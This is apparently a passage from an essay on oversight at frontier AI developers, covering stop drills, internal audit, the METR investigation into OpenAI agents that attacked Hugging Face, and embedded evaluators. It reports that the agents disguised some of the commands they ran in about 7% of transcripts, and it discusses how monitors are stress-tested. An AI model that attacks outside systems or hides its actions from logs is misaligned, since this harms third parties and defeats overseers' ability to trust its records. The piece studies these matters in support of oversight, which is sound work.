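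Two reviewers working separately can provide a check without planted faults. If the first finds 15 real faults, the second finds 12, and nine are the same, the first reviewer found 75% of the second's faults. Her 15 are probably about 75% of the total, which suggests there are about 20 faults, of which the two have found 18. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults.

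Testing influence requires managers to believe that a planted fault is real, which means deceiving them for a while. The auditor must be able to remove every planted fault before launch, even if everyone else misses it, and should tell the managers about the test afterwards. If she runs such tests too often, managers may dismiss a real objection as another test.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently worked with METR, an outside group, on "a monitor stress testing exercise". Such an exercise can show whether a monitor detects bad behaviour, but not whether anyone would then stop a valuable training run.

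### Stop drills

A stop drill tests how quickly a challenge can stop a running job. Someone outside the research team raises a false but realistic alert about the job, then times each stage of the response. A responder might answer after four minutes, spend 15 minutes finding the job's owner and argue with him for 40 minutes before the system stops the job in 35 seconds. That response would take about an hour, and faster shutdown software would hardly shorten it.

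The drill should use a job that people would mind losing, because they would be less reluctant to stop a worthless one. If a pause costs $10,000 an hour, four one-hour drills a year cost $40,000. Some drills should happen at night or when the job's owner is unreachable, and the automatic stop should fail in at least one, as it did at OpenAI in September. Drills should also test whether the owner can restart the job without permission. Staff learn from drills they know about in advance, but surprise drills better show how they would behave in an emergency.

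### Internal audit

Internal audit is better placed to run these tests than the challengers, who shouldn't assess themselves, or the executives they challenge, who have an interest in the results. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should have a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates how well the company manages risk. The team's head, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, typically through an audit committee.

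In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how much to trust that report.

Auditors could check whether a developer skipped tests for a dangerous capability, whether its laboratory results predict behaviour in real use, whether the people who built a model also interpreted its results, and whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Schuett thinks staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be so expensive. He suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents. Auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, though he admits that this isn't typically their job.

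Auditors of the challenge process should trace past objections to their outcomes. They should also talk to people who had doubts but never objected, since those doubts won't be in the files.

An auditor should not approve releases, because she would later have to judge her own decisions and would face the same pressure to meet launch dates as everyone else. If reviewers never saw half the test results, for example, she can tell the board, which can delay the launch. Because she cannot stop a release herself, she needs to be able to call the committee's chair directly if she discovers a problem the night before.

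*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out four design choices:

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the technical systems around them, or governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer but can miss technical failures |
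| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside. Outsiders look more independent but need sensitive information. A mixture takes more coordination |
| Frequency | Yearly, several times a year, after a surprise, or continuously using software | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of the teams under review. Continuous auditing reduces that burden but is expensive to set up |
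| Access | Policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical material | Deeper access gives stronger evidence but increases the risk of leaks |

A challenge process is part of governance, and according to the paper, governance can look sound while technical controls fail. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but it did not fix known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who wants to know whether staff can stop a training run should therefore look at the logs as well as the policy. Without interviews and incident records, she can assess how a control should work but not whether people use it.

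Yearly audits are normal in other industries. The paper gives an average of about 110 days between major AI model releases, so a developer might release three models between one audit and the next. The paper suggests yearly audits for governance and more frequent ones where things change quickly or after a serious incident. A company can also order a narrower review, which takes six to eight weeks.

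The paper's preferred staffing model is a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Auditors recruited from the developer's own safety team would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped to design. Access to sensitive material can also be limited. For example, OpenAI once let Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

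One of the three weaknesses of internal audit that Schuett describes is capture, in which senior managers informally influence auditors who are independent on paper. An auditor who hopes to work for the head of research one day has a reason to be lenient. Another weakness is that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit that found serious flaws could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in a developer's own interest, because rushed releases can be expensive. For example, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

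Lack of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly, because few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though the auditors may not be the cause. When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence from those companies.

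### The outside investigation at OpenAI

Outside investigators can avoid some of these pressures. After the attack on Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

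METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in it, the company invited them back twice and provided fuller records. This is a modest example of outsiders' objections changing the access a company gave them.

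The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts of what agents had done, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore check whether the system under review can alter them.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that, apart from the cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly because it worried that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but considering this when drafting is a mild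 form of the capture that Schuett describes, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it.

The report is strong evidence about what the agents did but much weaker evidence about internal challenge, because it concentrates on the models' behaviour and doesn't cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. It doesn't establish who approved the restart of testing on 7 July or whether anyone objected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations that also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. These investigations could take weeks or months.

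### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the work itself, but the argument is sound, especially as OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack.

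Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started there by 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people may publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
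| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
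| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the decision.

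Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit that does narrow reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that a laboratory should not embed anyone who has other significant business with it.

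The rules on how Apollo can talk to OpenAI staff matter most for internal challenge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored her objection, Apollo might need to find emails showing this before it could report it. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

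thezvi welcomes the four assessments but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. They may well be angry with the company, but the published terms support part of their case. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it plans a second Transluce assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

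Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic could address this by publishing, with each report, a list of what they changed because of it, what they declined to change, and why. Such a list would be closer to a test of influence.
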